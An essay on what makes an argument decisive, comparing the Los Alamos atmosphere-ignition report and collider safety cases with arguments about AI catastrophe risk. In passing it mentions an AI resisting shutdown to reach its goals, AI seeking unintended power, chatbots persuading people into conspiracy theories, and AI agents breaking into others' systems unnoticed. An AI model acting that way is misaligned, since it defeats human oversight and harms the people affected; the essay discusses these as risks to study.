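Sarah McGrath and Thomas Kelly argue that van Inwagen's neutral listeners couldn't exist in the clearest cases of success. The best possible argument would be an obviously valid one from premises that everybody knows, but perfectly rational listeners would already have drawn its conclusion, so none of them could be neutral. Hu replies in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?* that people can know two facts, and be able to follow any inference, without having considered the facts together.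 Something like this seems to have happened to Geoffrey Hinton. He must have known for decades that computers can copy a neural network exactly, but until 2023 he hadn't connected this with the question of whether machines would overtake people. An argument can therefore change an expert's mind without containing any new facts.

*Knockdown Arguments* (Ballantyne, 2013) defines a knockdown argument as one that anyone would be strongly irrational to reject if they understand it and have no reason to doubt that they do. This standard doesn't depend on who agrees, since experts might all reject a knockdown argument because they are biased, or all accept a terrible one. Even a knockdown argument can have a false conclusion. Before Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity, physicists had what Ballantyne considers knockdown arguments that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether, which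 doesn't exist.

Ballantyne also thinks that knockdown arguments in science carry over to philosophy. If geologists can prove that continents move, they have also proved that there is a real world for continents to move in. *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015) counters that an argument can be conclusive in one setting and beg the question in another. In debates about AI, for example, the argument that an advanced AI will resist being shut down because that would stop it from reaching its goals may convince researchers who already assume that such AIs will have goals, but many skeptics dispute that assumption.

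A *sound* argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, a *persuasive* argument changes people's minds, and a *decisive* argument ought to change them, given what they can check. The arguments for the ether were decisive in 1900 but not sound. When chatbots talk people into conspiracy theories, their arguments are persuasive but neither sound nor decisive. Somebody may already have written a sound argument for AI doom that isn't decisive, because one of its premises is a fact about AI that nobody can verify yet. A skeptic could reasonably remain unconvinced by such an argument even though its conclusion is true.

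Scientists find decisive arguments far more often than philosophers do. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers on 30 major questions, in which only one answer had more than 80% support. By contrast, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Chalmers quotes van Inwagen, who observes that physicists have a large body of settled theory and accurate measurements to work with. The dispute about AI is mostly about what AI systems will do, so its subject matter resembles that of physics, but so far neither side has much settled theory or measurement.

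### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the 1940s, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In hot enough air, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat nearby air and spread the reaction around the world. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller explained in a 1946 report why this wouldn't happen. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot air loses energy quickly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the surrounding air.

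The three physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they deliberately overestimated it, and they still found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around a hundred billion degrees, where losses were about twice the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would take the energy of more than a million kilograms of fission fuel, and the Nagasaki bomb had used up about one kilogram. In the abstract, which Physics Today quotes, they say this would require bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration." They also found that even with such a bomb, collisions between light and electrons would drain away still more energy as the hot region grew.

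The physicist Adrian Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, says that the report "fairly definitively refuted" the danger. The report gave no probability. A figure of three in a million has circulated since, but Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced it. The report's conclusion is also more cautious than its reputation. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

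The report came out a year after the first nuclear test, so it wasn't the reason physicists went ahead. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said in 1991 that they had already known ignition was impossible. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it really has.

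### Cosmic rays and colliders

Particle colliders raised similar fears decades later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a particle of "strange matter" that would convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Another fear was that empty space might collapse into a different state.

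The main reassurance came from cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, many at much higher energies, and the Moon and stars have survived.

This simple version has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at high speed, whereas a head-on collision in a machine could leave a slow particle behind, with more time to do damage. One team of physicists therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter from these collisions, and it would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The team used the number of stars astronomers see exploding to calculate a risk below two in a billion for each year RHIC ran.

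RHIC had been operating for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth and Moon even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets much older than ours. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

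Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made a three-layered argument that black holes produced at the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If they are all wrong, a stable black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably keep its electric charge and get stuck in the Earth, so the Earth's survival shows that stable black holes are harmless. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

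None of these arguments was short. The calculation about strange matter had around 30 steps, so it would not have met Logan Zoellner's demand for a sentence or two. The arguments were strong because many of their premises were measurements, such as how often stars explode. The physicists also left large margins and, at least for black holes, added backup arguments that didn't depend on the main one.

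### Why nobody has an argument like this about AI

The case for AI doom depends on quantities such as how often a highly capable AI would seek power that nobody meant it to have. Researchers can count such incidents in today's models, but they can't yet measure this rate in a system that could beat humanity. They also lack natural evidence like the cosmic ray collisions that physicists cited to argue that particle colliders were safe, because nobody has seen AI built on another planet. The closest precedent may be the extinction of less intelligent species, and skeptics doubt that it applies.

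Arguments about AI doom also lack a margin for error. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the most dangerous assumptions they could and still concluded that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. A decisive argument for doom would have to show that disaster follows even from the assumptions most favorable to survival. Joseph Carlsmith's argument can't meet that standard, since his low guesses gave a risk of about 1%. His high guesses gave about 40%, so his premises don't support a decisive argument for safety either.

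Showing that something is safe can also be easier than showing that it is dangerous, because one well-understood obstacle is enough. A fire, for example, can't spread if it always loses more heat than it gains. Someone who argues that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that every obstacle will fail, including the ones nobody has thought of. Nitrogen also behaves the same way whatever physicists publish about it, while a convincing warning about AI could lead governments to prevent the disaster it predicts. Advocates can avoid this problem by arguing only about what will happen if development continues unimpeded.

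METR's October 2026 review is probably the closest equivalent to the Los Alamos report, because it relied mainly on the limited capability of Anthropic's models, which evaluators can measure. Its reassurance applies only to those models, much as the Los Alamos abstract was partly about the bombs of its time. But the physicists had also found an effect that would keep bigger bombs from igniting the air. For more capable AI, safeguards and training would have to provide similar protection, and METR gave them much less weight than limited capability.

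### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

When an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, that is the risk if the argument is right. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", by which they mean that its theory and model are good enough for the purpose and its calculations are correct. The full probability of the catastrophe is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

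where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic for most research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Skilled physicists make serious mistakes too. In 1954, a hydrogen bomb that Los Alamos scientists expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. So the collider risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ that Mangano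 spoke of, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), could at most be the risk if the physics is right.

Ord and colleagues thought the LHC's safety report needed more support because its argument might be flawed. If society should accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for a figure that low. Their judgment seems too harsh, because a flawed argument for safety usually still has a true conclusion. For example, when Tegmark and Bostrom fixed the flaw in the RHIC argument, their upper limit on the risk was lower than the original.

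Doubt about an argument that AI is dangerous limits how far the argument can raise someone's estimate of the risk. Suppose an argument, if sound, would make an AI-caused existential catastrophe 95% likely, and a skeptic would otherwise put the risk at 0.12%. The more the skeptic doubts the argument, the closer their estimate should stay to 0.12%.

| Skeptic's chance that the argument is sound | Skeptic's new estimate |
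|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 48% |

After hearing an argument for doom, a skeptic's estimate can barely exceed the chance they give the argument of being sound, so a stronger conclusion hardly helps. If they put that chance at 10%, changing the conclusion from "doom is 95% likely" to "doom is certain" adds only half a percentage point to their estimate. If a way to check a doubtful premise raised the chance to 20%, their estimate would double from 9.5% to 19%.

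The formula pulls very high and very low estimates toward the middle. If someone believes an argument that puts doom at 95%, but allows a 20% chance that it is flawed and would put the risk at 10% if it were, their estimate should be 78%. If a skeptic at 0.12% allows a 5% chance that their reassuring arguments are flawed, and would also put the risk at 10% if they were, their estimate should be about 0.6%, five times as high.

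### Telling a good argument from a persuasive one

Hu raises the worry that van Inwagen's test has little practical use, because nobody can know how ideal listeners would react. Researchers have to work with real people, who may accept an argument because it is well written or reject it because they dislike the conclusion. Several tests can help separate these influences from the quality of the argument.

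Researchers could test an argument against a placebo, meaning a text that sounds like an argument for the conclusion but gives no reason to believe it. A stricter test would use two copies of the same essay, one without its main premise. If both copies raise readers' estimates by six points, the premise contributed nothing. Researchers could also give both copies to people who already worry about AI and see whether they notice the missing premise.

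Another test is to have equally good writers argue for the opposite view. If both essays move readers equally far in opposite directions, the shifts probably reflect the writing more than the evidence. Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for safety reports, with one team assessing the risk, another trying to demonstrate it, and each repeatedly criticizing the other's work.

The table lists these and other tests, along with the study that came closest to meeting each one.

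| Test | Closest study | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo argument | AI Impacts' poll, with its argument about music | About 45 readers per argument |
| Equally polished arguments for the opposite view | Chatbot trial on conspiracy theories | Not about AI risk |
| Check that people understood the argument | 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which each side gave the other's best arguments | Only 22 people |
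| Counterarguments with replies | Soares's event at Harvard | No control group |
| Effect on well-informed people | 2023 adversarial collaboration | Skeptics chosen for their low estimates |
| Effect that lasts | Gates's interviews, with a follow-up after five or six months | Didn't record which beliefs changed, or in which direction |
| Premises turned into forecasts that resolve | 2023 adversarial collaboration, with questions about events by 2030 | Few answers so far |

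Two other studies partly met a test. Hoes and Gilardi also used headlines about AI's benefits, and in Severin Field's survey, the article that didn't mention AGI served as a placebo.

The adversarial collaboration met the most tests but barely changed the skeptics' views, and the Harvard event changed the views of newcomers but not of self-described experts. Either the usual arguments for doom work mainly on people who haven't heard the objections, or the arguments are good and informed people have already taken them into account. To find out which, researchers need to study why informed people remain unpersuaded.

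Asking forecasters about each premise separately is a good way to tell whether they disagree with part of the argument or would resist its conclusion whatever the evidence. Those who would resist it regardless will tend to reject every premise, or accept them all and still refuse the conclusion. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument instead mainly doubted that an AI disaster would grow until people lost control for good, which looks like a real disagreement about one part of the argument.

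Most of these tests can show only that people are responding to reasons, but turning premises into forecasts also provides evidence about whether the premises are true. Suppose an advocate makes three predictions that follow from the case for doom and gives each an 80% chance, while skeptics give each 20%. If the predictions are independent and all three come true, they favor the advocate's view by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. A skeptic who had given that view a 1% chance of being right should now give it 39%. If the risk of doom is 20% on the advocate's view and 0.12% otherwise, the skeptic's estimate of the risk rises from 0.3% to about 8%. If all three predictions fail, they favor the skeptics' view by the same factor of 64.

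The two sides would have to agree on the predictions in advance, and the search for cruxes in 2023 showed how hard it is to find questions that matter to both. The premise that the superforecasters doubted most is especially hard to test, because nobody can fully test whether people would contain an AI disaster without having one. Smaller incidents can test parts of it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents broke into someone else's systems, and OpenAI didn't notice before the victim reported it. Forecasters could predict whether the next company in that position will notice first.
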